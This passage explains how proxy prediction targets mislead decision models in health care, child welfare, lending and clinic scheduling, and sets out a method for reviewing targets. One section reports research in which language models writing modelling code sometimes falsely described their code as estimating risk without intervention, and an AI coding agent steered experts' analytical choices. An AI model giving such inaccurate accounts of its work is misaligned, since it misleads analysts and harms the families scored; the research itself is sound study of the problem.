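By this measure, the model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but its flags on the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. It flagged non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, and its flags on the two groups were about equally likely to be correct. DWP said it would retrain the model. Caseworkers don't know which requests the model has flagged, and they also receive a random sample of low-risk ones, so the scores shouldn't influence their decisions much.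 But the caseworkers' own biases can still affect the label and distort comparisons between groups.

### Why more inputs can make a prediction worse

Developers usually give a model all the information they have, expecting it to ignore whatever doesn't help. With a proxy target, this can backfire.

If groups A and B are equally large at every level of illness, a model given only the number of conditions each person has will predict $1,750 per condition, the average of the two groups. It predicts cost less accurately than before, with an error of $1,750 for anyone with seven conditions, but people in both groups now qualify at seven conditions. If the developers add last year's bill, the model can calculate each person's cost per condition. Its cost predictions become perfect, and the entry requirements go back to six conditions for A and eight for B.

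Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove when this happens. Let f(X) be the best prediction of the proxy Y from the existing inputs, and f(X, Z) the best prediction once developers add another input Z. If we measure both predictions by their average squared error against the true outcome Y*, then

error with Z − error without Z = E[Var(f(X, Z) | X)] − 2 E[Cov(f(X, Z), Y* | X)]

The first term on the right is the amount by which Z spreads out the predictions for people who otherwise look the same, and it is never negative. The second is positive only if the changes Z makes to the predictions tend to go in the direction of the truth. Z therefore makes the predictions worse if it moves them in the wrong direction or in a direction unrelated to the truth.

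When the prediction is linear in Z, the condition is simpler. Developers should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, it is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. They should also leave it out if it is related only to the proxy, as last year's bill is in the example. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, the usual advice holds and an extra input does no harm.

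The paper's main example is arrest. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to be arrested that many times where there are more police. A model of arrests will correctly predict that this person is more likely to be arrested again, but a judge who reads the score as a forecast of crime will wrongly conclude that they are more likely to offend.

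Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated this with behaviour and policing each affecting arrests at a strength of 0.4, and a person's behaviour persisting over time to a similar degree. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the equations in the 2023 preprint give the following errors, on a scale where guessing the average for everyone scores 1.00.

| Inputs | Error for later arrests | Error for later behaviour |
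|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.91 | 1.07 |

Adding neighbourhood improves the prediction of arrests but makes the prediction of behaviour worse than a guess. The sign condition is sufficient, but not necessary, for predictions of behaviour to be better without neighbourhood. In these equations, the condition holds only while the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour is below about 0.09, but leaving neighbourhood out gives better predictions until the effect reaches about 0.37.

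Nobody can check the sign for the true outcome without data on that outcome. The researchers also used 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county to compare a model based on age and past arrests with one that also knew whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. They had real data on re-arrests but had to simulate re-offending. The model without the policing input predicted re-offending better when the simulation assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to re-offend than others of the same age and record. The model with that input did better when the simulation assumed they were sufficiently more likely to re-offend. The choice of inputs therefore depended on an assumption about crime and policing that the arrest data could not confirm.

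The health-cost records do include a measure of need. As described earlier, the same team's cost model found more high-need patients in those records when it was not given past spending and demographic details.

### Why removing race does not cure a biased target

Removing race from the model's inputs changes nothing in the example of groups A and B as long as last year's bill remains an input, because the groups differ in the bills that the model learns to predict. The health-cost algorithm didn't use race either.

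Removing every input that carries information about race is rarely practical, because postal codes, types of hospital visit and past spending all do, and many of these inputs also help predict need. Even the model that used only the number of conditions was fair to both groups only because the example assumed that doctors diagnose conditions equally well in both. If doctors diagnosed 90% of conditions in group A and 60% in group B, the count itself would put group B at a disadvantage.

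Removing race can also make it harder to correct the target. If a condition costs $1,500 in B and $2,000 in A, an analyst can correct for the difference by multiplying B's bills by four-thirds before training the model, but only if the analyst knows who belongs to B. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson describes several responses to unequal risk scores, including the exclusion of inputs closely correlated with race, as "at best superficial and at worst counterproductive". The result on added inputs is a partial exception, since leaving out neighbourhood can improve predictions of crime. But the reason to leave it out is how policing produces arrests, and an input's correlation with race isn't enough reason to exclude it.

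## When does an accurate prediction answer the wrong question?

A prediction target can mislead even when the records contain no measurement error. Suppose a hospital gives its most fragile patients intensive care and most of them recover. A model trained on the hospital's records will give similar patients low risk scores. If a doctor takes a low score as a reason to skip intensive care, patients could die whom that care would have saved. The doctor needs to know how these patients would do without intensive care, but the records only cover similar patients who received it.

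### How past decisions hide risk

Child welfare agencies in the United States receive more than 4.1 million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect. For each call, a worker decides whether to "screen in" the case, which opens an investigation into the family, or screen it out. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes agencies in four states that were developing or introducing risk scores to help with this decision. The models predict later events such as a "re-referral", another call about the same child.

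The worker needs to know how much danger a child faces if the agency does nothing. But the agency investigated many of the families in its records, and some of them then received counselling or home visits that made another call less likely. This problem is called decision dependency. X again stands for the information recorded about a case, and Y is 1 if a re-referral follows within six months and 0 if not. Y(0) is the outcome the case would have without an investigation, whether or not the agency actually investigated.

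- E[Y | X] is the average recorded outcome among cases with the same X. It answers the question "How often did cases like this lead to another call, given what the agency did about them?"
- E[Y(0) | X] is the average outcome the same cases would have had if the agency had investigated none of them. It answers "How often would cases like this lead to another call if we did nothing?"

Ordinary training estimates the first quantity, but the worker needs the second. Suppose an agency has received 100 calls about families it already knew and 100 about families new to it.

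| | Known families | New families |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of re-referral without an investigation | 60% | 30% |
| Risk of re-referral with an investigation | 10% | unknown |
| Share the agency investigated | 80% | 0% |
| Recorded re-referral rate | 20% | 30% |

The recorded re-referral rate for known families is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. A model that predicts recorded outcomes therefore ranks new families above known ones, although known families are twice as likely to be re-referred if nobody investigates. If the agency follows the ranking and moves its investigators to the new families, re-referrals among the 100 known families will rise from 20 to 60.

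If the agency's choices among similar families had nothing to do with their risk, then

recorded risk = untreated risk − (share treated × reduction in risk from treatment)

For known families, this is 60% − (0.8 × 50 points) = 20%. If the agency investigated the same share of every type of family, and investigations lowered every family's risk by the same number of points, all the scores would be too low by the same amount and the ranking would not change. The ranking can be wrong when the term in brackets differs between types. Workers try to investigate the most dangerous cases, so the model will tend to underestimate risk most where they chose well and the help worked.

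*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) examines records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the agency screened in about half of the cases and the recorded re-referral rate was 25%. The paper estimates that the rate would have been 30% if the agency had screened out every case and 20% if it had screened in every case. Recorded and untreated risk therefore differ by a modest five points on average, but the average doesn't determine how many families a model would rank in the wrong order.

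As with measurement error, the usual tests won't reveal the problem. In the example, the misleading model is perfectly calibrated. A model that correctly gave known families an untreated risk of 60% would seem to overestimate their risk threefold, and a reviewer might reject it.

Fairness checks have the same weakness, because a model can treat groups equally when judged by recorded outcomes but unequally when judged by the outcomes people would have had without treatment. Coston, Mishler and colleagues prove that a model that meets the first standard also meets the second only under strong conditions, which they consider unlikely to hold in general. In their experiments, existing methods for making a model fairer by recorded outcomes sometimes made it less fair by untreated ones.

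### Estimating the risk without treatment

Developers can often correct for decision dependency by training the model only on people who did not receive the treatment. With T = 1 for cases the agency investigated and T = 0 for the rest, the reasoning is

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

Of the 20 known families the agency didn't investigate, 12 were the subject of another call, so the estimate is correctly 60%. The second equality holds because the recorded outcome of an untreated case is its outcome without treatment. It also requires that investigating one family doesn't affect another family's outcome, which is a reasonable assumption for child welfare.

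The first equality depends on *no unmeasured confounding*, which means that X includes everything that affected both the agency's decision and the outcome without treatment. Suppose workers could hear in some callers' voices that a child was in immediate danger, and investigated those cases first. The known families they left alone would be safer than the ones they investigated, and 60% would be too low for known families as a whole. A reviewer couldn't detect this from the data, because nobody saw what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation. Coston, Mishler and colleagues think the assumption may be reasonable for their data because the variables cover most of what the screeners use. A reviewer could test that view by asking the screeners what else influences them.

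The method also needs *overlap*, meaning that every type of case must have had some chance of going untreated. If an agency investigates every report of a broken bone, it has no records of what happens when it doesn't, and the model can only extrapolate from other cases. One solution is to leave such cases out, since the agency will investigate them anyway, but this works only as long as the agency keeps that rule.

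Another way to estimate the same quantity is to weight each untreated case by 1 divided by the chance that a case like it went untreated. The 20 untreated known families each had a 20% chance of going untreated, so each counts as five, and their 12 re-referrals count as 60 among all 100 known families. Weighted this way, the untreated cases resemble the full set of calls, but the method relies on the same assumptions.

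Testing also needs a correction, because treated and untreated cases differ and a model may do better or worse on one set than on the other. For example, agencies are more likely to investigate people with a history of abuse, whose longer files may make risk easier to predict. Coston, Mishler and colleagues therefore recommend a "doubly robust" method, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of the agency's past decisions. It can give a sound estimate even if only one of the two models is right.

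None of this corrects for measurement error in the target. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* gives the example of a patient who is left out of a care programme and has a heart attack that no doctor diagnoses. In the programme, the patient would not have had a heart attack, but doctors would have mistakenly diagnosed one. Training on untreated patients would still teach the model that this patient was healthy. In the paper's experiments, models that corrected for only treatment effects or only measurement error remained unreliable.

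### Outcomes that nobody could record

The child welfare agency has a recorded outcome for every family, though the outcomes follow different decisions. With selective labels, as in the earlier bank example, some people have no recorded outcome.

Suppose 100 people with short credit histories apply for a loan. Loan officers interview them and lend to the 20 who have steady jobs, but don't record the jobs in the database. Two of the 20 default. Of the 80 the officers refused, 32 would have defaulted. A model trained on the loans will predict a default rate of 10% for anyone with a short credit history, and it will look accurate when the bank tests it on other past loans. If the bank then replaces its officers with the model and lends to all 100, 34 will default.

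The bank wants to know how likely an applicant is to default *if it lends to them*. It can estimate this from its records under the same assumptions as before, except that every type of applicant must now have had some chance of getting a loan. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova explain in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* that developers generally have to measure every factor that affects both the decision and the outcome. Here the missing factor is whether the applicant has a steady job. If the officers had recorded it, the model would have learned that the 10% figure applies to people with steady jobs, and the bank could have seen that it had no evidence about the others.

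The bank could get that evidence by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though some of them would default. Adjusting the model for fairness would not replace this evidence. Coston, Mishler and colleagues cite research on this type of data which found that fairness corrections were not enough to give groups equal treatment once refused applicants were counted too.

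### Risk and benefit

Even a correct estimate of untreated risk may not identify the people a programme would help most. If Y is something bad, such as a hospital stay, and Y(1) is the outcome with treatment, then

expected benefit = E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y(1) | X]

Suppose a nurse's visits reduce the yearly risk of a hospital stay from 80% to 75% for patients with advanced heart failure, and from 40% to 15% for patients with early heart failure. If the nurse has ten places and gives them to the patients at highest risk, she will prevent one hospital stay every two years. If she gives them to patients with early heart failure, she will prevent five in the same time.

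*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) uses data from an experiment that randomly assigned reminders to renew financial aid applications among more than 53,000 college students. The researchers estimated how much a reminder would help each student, using a causal forest. They then compared two ways of choosing whom to remind, either the students with the largest estimated effects or those least likely to renew on their own. Students with an intermediate risk of not renewing gained the most, according to a summary in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024). A plausible reason is that students who are almost certain to renew don't need a reminder, while many of those least likely to renew have problems that a reminder can't solve.

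*Comparing Targeting Strategies* used data from five randomised trials in different fields. Choosing people by expected benefit did substantially better than choosing them by risk, even when the estimates of benefit were biased. But this result assumes that a model can estimate benefit reliably. The researchers simulated such a model using outcomes they had observed directly. An organisation that has to choose people in advance doesn't have those outcomes, so the result doesn't show how much it would gain with the data it has.

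Estimates of benefit are harder to get because they require outcomes both with and without treatment, ideally from a randomised trial, and few organisations have run one. The agency in the earlier example can estimate new families' risk but not their benefit, because it has never investigated any of them.

An estimate of benefit is also the difference between two other estimates, so it combines the errors of both. Suppose a trial includes 200 similar patients and treats 100 of them. In the following year, 40% of the untreated patients and 30% of the treated ones go to hospital. The estimated untreated risk is 40%, give or take about 10 percentage points. The estimated benefit is 10 points, give or take about 13, so these results are consistent with the treatment doing nothing for these patients. Ranking many small groups by estimates like these would mostly sort them by chance.

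Risk is a good stand-in for benefit if a treatment removes the same proportion of everyone's risk. If it removes a quarter, a patient at 40% risk gains 10 percentage points and a patient at 20% gains 5, so ranking by risk and ranking by benefit give the same order. Even when the proportions differ, nobody can gain more than their whole risk, so a low risk score still rules out a large benefit. An organisation with trial data can also estimate each person's risk and then check how the treatment effect changes with it. *Individualized treatment effect was predicted best by modeling baseline risk in interaction* (2022) favours this approach, as its title indicates.

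There can also be a moral or legal reason to put risk first. Coston, Mishler and colleagues describe looking for the riskiest cases as standard practice in child welfare, because agencies must respond whenever they have significant suspicion that a child is in danger. An agency could hardly ignore a child in grave danger just because another family would respond better to counselling. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) points out that anti-poverty programmes also typically direct benefits to the most deprived households, which are not necessarily the ones that would gain the most.

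The case for targeting by risk is therefore strongest where the duty is to the people in most danger, or where nobody has good evidence on who benefits. It is weakest for cheap interventions like a reminder, which an organisation can easily test in a trial and may do little for people with serious problems. In both cases the relevant risk is the risk without treatment, E[Y(0) | X]. A model trained on recorded outcomes doesn't estimate that risk if past treatment worked.

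### Goals the target leaves out

Most decisions serve several goals, but a model usually predicts one outcome. *Omitted payoffs* are the goals that the target leaves out. For instance, Coston and colleagues note in their paper on validity that judges deciding on pretrial release consider both the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing and the chance of a new crime.

Suppose one defendant has a 30% chance of missing a hearing and a 2% chance of committing a violent offence. Another has a 15% chance of missing a hearing and a 10% chance of committing a violent offence. A perfect model of missed hearings ranks the first defendant as the higher risk. But if the judge considers a violent offence ten times as bad as a missed hearing, the second defendant is the higher risk overall, with a weighted score of 15 + (10 × 10) = 115, compared with 30 + (10 × 2) = 50 for the first.

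Even if the developers collected more data on missed hearings and predicted both outcomes, someone would still have to make a value judgement about how much worse a violent offence is than a missed hearing. Developers who choose a single target make that judgement without stating it, because they give every other outcome a weight of zero.

Omitted payoffs can also make a model look better than the people it is meant to advise. If researchers compare the judge with the model only on missed hearings, the judge's decision to release the first defendant and detain the second will count as a mistake. This is unfair because the judge was also trying to prevent violence. But a judge who performs badly on missed hearings may just be bad at predicting them, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that every departure from the model reflects another legitimate goal.

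The intervention can itself be a burden. An investigation is intrusive for a family even when it finds nothing wrong, and a model that predicts re-referrals doesn't measure this. An agency therefore has to weigh the intrusion separately when it chooses its threshold.

### Can language models choose the right target?

Analysts increasingly ask large language models to write their modelling code, which can leave the choice of prediction target to the language model. Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would account for past decisions. They tested six models in August 2026 and five newer ones in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

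Each prompt described a dataset, showed ten rows and asked for code to build a predictive model. The three settings were child welfare screening, a care programme for patients with complex illnesses, and job training. In each, the right target was the outcome without the intervention: re-referral if the agency screened the case out, medical cost without the programme, or earnings without the training.

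The researchers wrote seven versions of the prompt. One gave only the task and the data. Three explained in plain language how the decision could affect outcomes and how staff would use the scores, with increasing detail about the target. The others gave the formal target and assumption, the training procedure, or all three. Each model answered every version 30 times per dataset, for 9,240 responses in total. The table shows how often the code used a suitable method, such as training only on untreated cases.

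| What the prompt added | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Earlier | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain-language context, least detailed | Earlier | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Earlier | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models can clearly apply the method, but they often don't without a hint. The results with plain-language context are less reassuring than they look, because an analyst would have to have already spotted the problem to write the context used in the child welfare version. That context mentioned that outcomes might depend on screening and that the model could use the screening decision during training.

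The task in the prompt without guidance was also to model re-referral, so code that predicted recorded re-referrals followed the literal request. But according to the same prompt, the scores would inform screening decisions and investigated families had received services. A careful human analyst should have noticed the conflict, and it seems fair to expect the same of a language model doing the same work.

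The settings aren't equally informative. The job-training data are famous among researchers who study cause and effect, and Zhang and Coston suspect the models saw such work in training. The healthcare result is the worst, but only about 0.9% of those patients were in the programme, so ignoring its effect would barely change most predictions. Child welfare is probably the best guide, because the agency in those synthetic records investigated about half of the cases.

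Without guidance, the newer models often described the problem in words but didn't correct for it in the code. This happened in 57% of child welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of job training responses. Of the 86 such responses in child welfare, 63 included a warning that the code did not estimate risk without an intervention. An analyst who ran the code without reading the explanation would not learn of the problem.

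Some responses gave a false assurance, which is worse. In one, the predictive model was trained on both investigated and uninvestigated cases but was described as ranking cases by their risk "if a case were not screened in". Such misleading claims appeared in 8.1% of the earlier models' responses to the three plain-language prompts, but in only 0.15% of the newer models' responses.

Even suitable code is right only if its assumptions hold. When prompted to write code that trains on untreated cases, the models nearly always did so, but they rarely stated any assumption behind the method (in 2.4% of the suitable responses from the earlier models and 21.1% from the newer ones).

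Another language model scored the responses, and nobody ran the code. The scoring looks reliable on the main question, since one of the researchers agreed with it on 104 of 105 responses from the newer models. The study covers only decision dependency, so it doesn't show whether language models would flag cost as a poor measure of health. Zhang and Coston also stress that an agency with a correct target must still decide whether it should use a predictive model at all.

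Analysts may not catch these mistakes. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI coding agent, identified as Claude Code in Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, without the specialists' knowledge. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Zhang and Coston report a figure of 92% for the choice of outcome measure.

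Both options were defensible, so the trial doesn't show that experts would accept a plainly wrong target. But many poor targets look defensible, as medical cost did. When the specialists later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. A reviewer who asks an analyst why a model predicts one outcome rather than another may therefore hear a good argument without learning that it came from the agent.

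## How can a reviewer judge a proxy target before deployment?

Reviewers can judge a target before anyone uses the model. They need only past cases, the model's scores for those cases, and separate evidence about what the decision should achieve. Two guides explain how. In the *Playbook*, Obermeyer and colleagues describe a method they developed while auditing algorithms for hospitals, insurers and other organisations. Coston and colleagues sketch a set of questions for people who are still deciding whether to build or buy a model. Together, the guides suggest seven steps:

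1. Name the decision and the action that follows from a score.
2. State the ideal target.
3. Find the actual target in the code or documents.
4. List how the two differ, and for whom.
5. Plot an independent measure of the ideal target against the score, group by group.
6. Compare whom the organisation would select under other plausible targets.
7. Reach a verdict.

Suppose a clinic has a model that predicts missed appointments. Such models are easy to get. *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows*, a review of eight trials by Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues, notes that Epic, whose electronic health records cover more than 45% of the US population, supplies one with its software. The clinic plans to double-book a slot when the patient in it will probably miss the visit. Later, it considers using the same scores to offer free rides to patients who might not come.

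### Ask what an oracle should predict

Coston and colleagues begin by asking what the decision should achieve, which criteria staff apply, and which decisions come before and after it. They then have the organisation imagine an oracle that can answer any question about the future, and choose what to ask it. Someone who screens calls about child abuse would ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The answer is the ideal target. Imagining an oracle stops people from considering only what their database holds. Coston and colleagues prefer open questions like this to a pre-release checklist, which encourages people to assume that the release will go ahead.

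To decide whether to double-book a slot, the clinic would ask the oracle whether the slot will be empty. To decide whether to offer a patient a ride, it would ask whether the patient would miss the visit without one and attend with one. The ideal target is therefore different for the two decisions, even though the model is the same.

The clinic should also write down what it thinks double-booking is for. A scheduler may have only voluntary absences in mind. Counting only those is right if the clinic sees a shared slot as a fair consequence of being unreliable, but not if it only wants to keep its doctors busy. Staff may disagree about this without realising it until someone asks.

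### Find the variable the model predicts

The people who use a model often don't know what it predicts. In an example from the *Playbook*, a reviewer asks a team leader about a "risk engine" and is told that it predicts risk. The reviewer learns only from the developer's promotional materials that it predicts a patient's costs over the next year.

A reviewer may not be able to identify the target from a product's name and purpose. Navigate, a tool that US colleges use to find students at risk of dropping out, has different targets at different colleges. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists three: enrolment until the next autumn, graduation within four years, and graduation at any time. A student who takes a year off to earn money would miss the first target but might still meet the third.

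A reviewer should find the code or written definition that creates the label, and note which event it records, over what period and for which people. For missed appointments, the reviewer needs to know whether a cancellation on the morning of the visit counts, and whether the clinic records a patient as absent if the receptionist turns her away for arriving late. If a vendor won't disclose the definition, the reviewer can't approve the target.

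### List how the targets differ, and for whom

If the clinic's model predicts whether a patient will miss an appointment without cancelling, the reviewer can compare the two uses side by side.

| | Double-booking | Free rides |
|---|---|---|
| Action after a high score | Book a second patient into the slot | Phone the patient and offer a ride |
| Ideal target | The slot will be empty | The patient will attend only with a ride |
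| Actual target | Patient neither attends nor cancels | Patient neither attends nor cancels |
| Main gap | Small for filling slots, but large if the clinic means voluntary absence | Many patients miss visits for reasons a ride can't fix |
| Cost of a false alarm | A patient who turns up has to wait | An unnecessary phone call |

Coston and colleagues ask whose recorded outcome is most likely to differ from the oracle's answer. In their child welfare example, families of colour and poorer families are more likely to be reported again, whatever the true danger to the child. They also ask when the organisation observes the outcome and whether its decisions affect that outcome. These questions should uncover the selective labels and decision dependency described earlier. At the clinic, patients whom staff phoned last year may have missed fewer visits because of the calls. People who never book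 because they can't travel don't appear in the records, although they may need a ride most.

Reviewers can use survey data to learn why patients miss visits. *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* describes a text-message survey of 186 patients who had missed an appointment. The most common reason, given by 22%, was that they hadn't known about the appointment, and a reminder would help these patients more than a ride.

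Absences can also reflect how a clinic is run. *Nudging New York* analysed 53,149 visits to a network of clinics for disadvantaged patients. The strongest predictor of a missed visit was whether the appointment was with a clinician who had a regular list of patients, followed by how far ahead the clinic had booked it. A high score may therefore depend more on the clinic's booking system than on the patient.

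### Plot need against the score

Obermeyer and colleagues recommend first checking how accurately the model predicts its actual target, the one it was trained on, because a model that does this badly for one group has a problem whatever the target is. But passing this check doesn't show that the target fits the decision, since the health-cost algorithm would have passed it too.

The *Playbook* therefore uses a second chart. The horizontal axis shows the score, divided into bands such as tenths. The vertical axis shows the average of an independent measure of the ideal target for the people in each band. Each group gets its own line, with error bars to show how much chance could have moved each point. Reviewers can read the chart as follows:

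- If the lines rise together, people with the same score have the same need, at least by this measure.
- If one group's line is higher, its members need more help than others with the same score, so they face a higher bar.
- If the lines are flat, the score doesn't track need for anyone, and it is no comfort that the groups look equal.
- If the error bars are wide, the chart hasn't shown that the groups are equal or that they differ.

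A gap matters most near the cut-off, where it changes who gets help. If the chart is hard to read, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest comparing the groups there statistically. More formal tests of a proxy also depend on the same independent measure.

Finding that measure is the hardest part. For a review of emergency triage, Obermeyer and colleagues asked doctors and experienced nushes to list the conditions they would least want to miss, then defined those conditions using diagnoses, test results and outcomes in the hospital's records. The existing triage method, which relies partly on how many resources a patient is likely to use, caught these conditions much better in white patients than in Black patients.

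Coston and colleagues warn that a measure used to check a target may have the same flaw as the target, so it helps to use one that a different organisation records. They cite a study of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores children's risk of being placed in foster care. Children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital later with an injury. The child welfare agency doesn't decide who goes to hospital, so this result supports the tool's target, although it doesn't show that the link between scores and injuries is equally strong for every group.

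At the clinic, the reviewer compares 1,000 patients from neighbourhoods with good bus service (group A) with 1,000 from neighbourhoods with poor bus service (group B). Staff phone everyone who missed a visit to ask why. In this invented example they all answer, but in practice the patients who are hardest to reach may also have the most trouble attending.

| Score | Patients in A | Patients in B | Missed the visit (A and B) | Missed it for lack of a ride (A) | Missed it for lack of a ride (B) |
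|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 400 | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| 30% | 200 | 300 | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| 50% | 100 | 300 | 50% | 8% | 30% |

Because the model is perfectly calibrated, a chart of missed visits would show one line for both groups, but B's line would be far above A's on a chart of visits missed for lack of a ride. Among patients with a score of 50%, 30% of those in B missed the visit for lack of a ride, compared with 8% in A. Another 20% in B and 42% in A missed it for reasons closer to voluntary. A clinic that treats the score as a measure of unreliability would therefore judge patients in B much too harshly.

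Under the ride scheme, a patient in A with a score of 50% ranks ahead of a patient in B with a score of 30%, although the patient in B is almost twice as likely to need the ride (15% against 8%).

### Compare who is selected

The chart compares people who have the same score, so it can't show that one group has more high scores. The reviewer also has to count the people each plan would select.

If the clinic double-books everyone with a score of 50%, it will double-book 100 patients in A and 300 in B. Half of the double-booked patients in each group will turn up, so 50 patients in A and 150 in B will share a slot. Patients in B are therefore three times as likely to share a slot, even though the model makes no systematic error about who will attend.

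*Overbooked and Overlooked* found a similar problem at a large specialty clinic where Black patients had a higher predicted risk of missing visits. Using about 40,000 appointments, the study found that advanced scheduling systems made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. Removing socioeconomic information from the data didn't eliminate the gap.

Retraining the clinic's model on voluntary absences would make it fairer to B in one sense but worse at predicting whether a slot will be empty. In the example, the 400 patients with the highest scores would then be all 300 patients in A whose original score was 30% or 50%, and 100 of those in B whose score was 50%. Only 160 of these 400 would miss their visits, compared with 200 under the original plan. The clinic would therefore fill fewer empty slots and cause 240 clashes instead of 200, with 190 of the 240 in group A.

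Changing the schedule works better than changing the target. *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling* kept the specialty clinic's predictions but added a second scheduling objective, to reduce the waiting time of the group that would otherwise wait longest. It reports that this eliminated the disparity without a significant increase in scheduling costs.

For the rides, the reviewer counts the patients on each list who need one. In total, 183 patients missed a visit because they had no ride.

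| Whom the clinic phones | Calls | Patients reached who lack a ride |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 400 | about 37 |
| Score of 50% | 400 | 98 |
| Highest need, judging by the survey | 400 | 105 |
| Score of 30% or more | 900 | 153 |

The missed-visit score finds far more of these patients than random selection would. A list based on the survey answers would add only seven, so a new model might not be worth its cost unless it used better information than neighbourhood and score. The clinic could gain much more by making extra calls. A new target made a much larger difference in the health-cost study, where places were scarce and expensive.

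### Reach a verdict

A reviewer has five options. The reviewer can approve the model if its score tracks the ideal target closely enough for every group and the people it selects are the ones the programme is for. If the target suits one decision but not another, the reviewer can approve the model for the first and forbid its use for the second. If the records contain a variable closer to the ideal target, the developers can retrain the model on it. If the records contain no such variable, the organisation can collect better data. If none of this is practical, or the model is no better than the current method, the reviewer should reject it.

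Obermeyer and colleagues normally try retraining first, then look for other data, and suspend or abandon the algorithm if both fail. In their example of collecting data for patients with diabetes, an organisation wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to those with high blood sugar. The usual method trains a model on all patients and treats those without a test result as having low blood sugar. The organisation instead trained its model only on tested patients, used it to score everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest scores. Tested and untested patients may differ in ways the model's data doesn't capture, so the kits are needed to reveal any errors.

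The clinic's reviewer should reject the double-booking plan as it stands. The target predicts empty slots well, but patients in B would do most of the extra waiting when a prediction is wrong. The reviewer could approve a narrower use in which the schedule also limits how long each group waits. The prospective test described earlier suggests that such a schedule could fill more slots. Oikonomidi and colleagues rate the effect of model-based overbooking on missed visits as uncertain, which isn't surprising, because booking a second patient doesn't make the first more likely to attend.

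The reviewer can approve the target for choosing whom to phone about rides, provided staff ask what the patient needs before offering anything. A patient in A who doesn't need a ride loses a minute on the phone. The clinic can also reduce the unfairness to B by phoning everyone with a score of at least 30%.

That verdict covers only the target, so the clinic still needs to find out whether rides reduce missed appointments. *Effect of interventions for non-emergent medical transportation* (Shekelle, Begashaw and colleagues, 2022) combined seven studies and found that the odds of missing an appointment were 37% lower with help such as rides or bus tickets. In the three controlled trials alone, the odds were 29% lower, but the results were compatible with no effect (odds ratio 0.71, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.14). One of these trials offered free rides to patients with Medicaid, the public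 insurance for people on low incomes. The group offered rides and the comparison group both missed 36.5% of appointments, and only 20% of the patients who could have had a ride took one.

The evidence for phone calls is stronger. In three randomised trials that Oikonomidi and colleagues reviewed, calls to high-risk patients typically cut missed visits by 39%. In another trial, calls from "patient navigators", who help people arrange their care, cut missed visits by 45%. In a study by researchers at Case Western Reserve University and the MetroHealth hospital system, outreach to patients with high scores improved attendance, especially among Black patients.

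One of the phone-call trials found that calls probably don't increase attendance, even though fewer patients missed visits without warning. Some patients presumably cancelled instead. A cancellation lets the clinic give the slot to someone else, but the patient who cancelled still doesn't see a doctor. The clinic should therefore judge its ride scheme by how many visits patients attend. If it used the model's target instead, it could count cancellations as successes.

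### Why developers seldom catch the problem

Developers usually test a model against the same label they trained it on, so their tests can't reveal a bad target. The fifteen data scientists in *Measurement as Bricolage*, eight in education and seven in healthcare, thought about validity. One of them pointed out that a patient might spend twelve hours in an emergency department because it was short of staff, which makes length of stay a poor measure of illness. But Guerdan and colleagues found that the data scientists also had to balance validity against how well a model could predict the target and whether it would work at other sites, in addition to the compromises for simplicity and cost described earlier.

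One interviewee wanted to predict complications of diabetes and started with heart disease. That proved difficult, so the interviewee switched to a measure of kidney function, which was easier to predict partly because it was so similar to some of the inputs. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter with a model for use in a clinic. Guerdan and colleagues call the gradual lowering of requirements "standard erosion" and suggest that teams set a minimum for each criterion before they start.

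Only one of the fifteen described dropping a project because of a flaw in its design. The model was meant to find patients at risk of coeliac disease among everyone at a general clinic. It predicted test results accurately, but the data scientist realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill. The results were therefore of little use for judging risk in other patients, and the accuracy figures did not reveal this problem.

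*Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, 2025) compared the prediction targets of published models with what their clinical goals required. It searched for papers from January 2023 to June 2024 that described models using the free text in health records to support clinical decisions. Ten of the 72 search results met its criteria, and three of those ten had a clear mismatch between target and goal.

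- One model sorted referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists. Its developers wanted it to follow the hospital's priority criteria, but trained it on past decisions that didn't always follow them. Relabelling the records by hand would have taken too long.
- Another was meant to detect depression earlier in cancer patients, because doctors often miss it. Its training data labelled patients with undiagnosed depression as not depressed.
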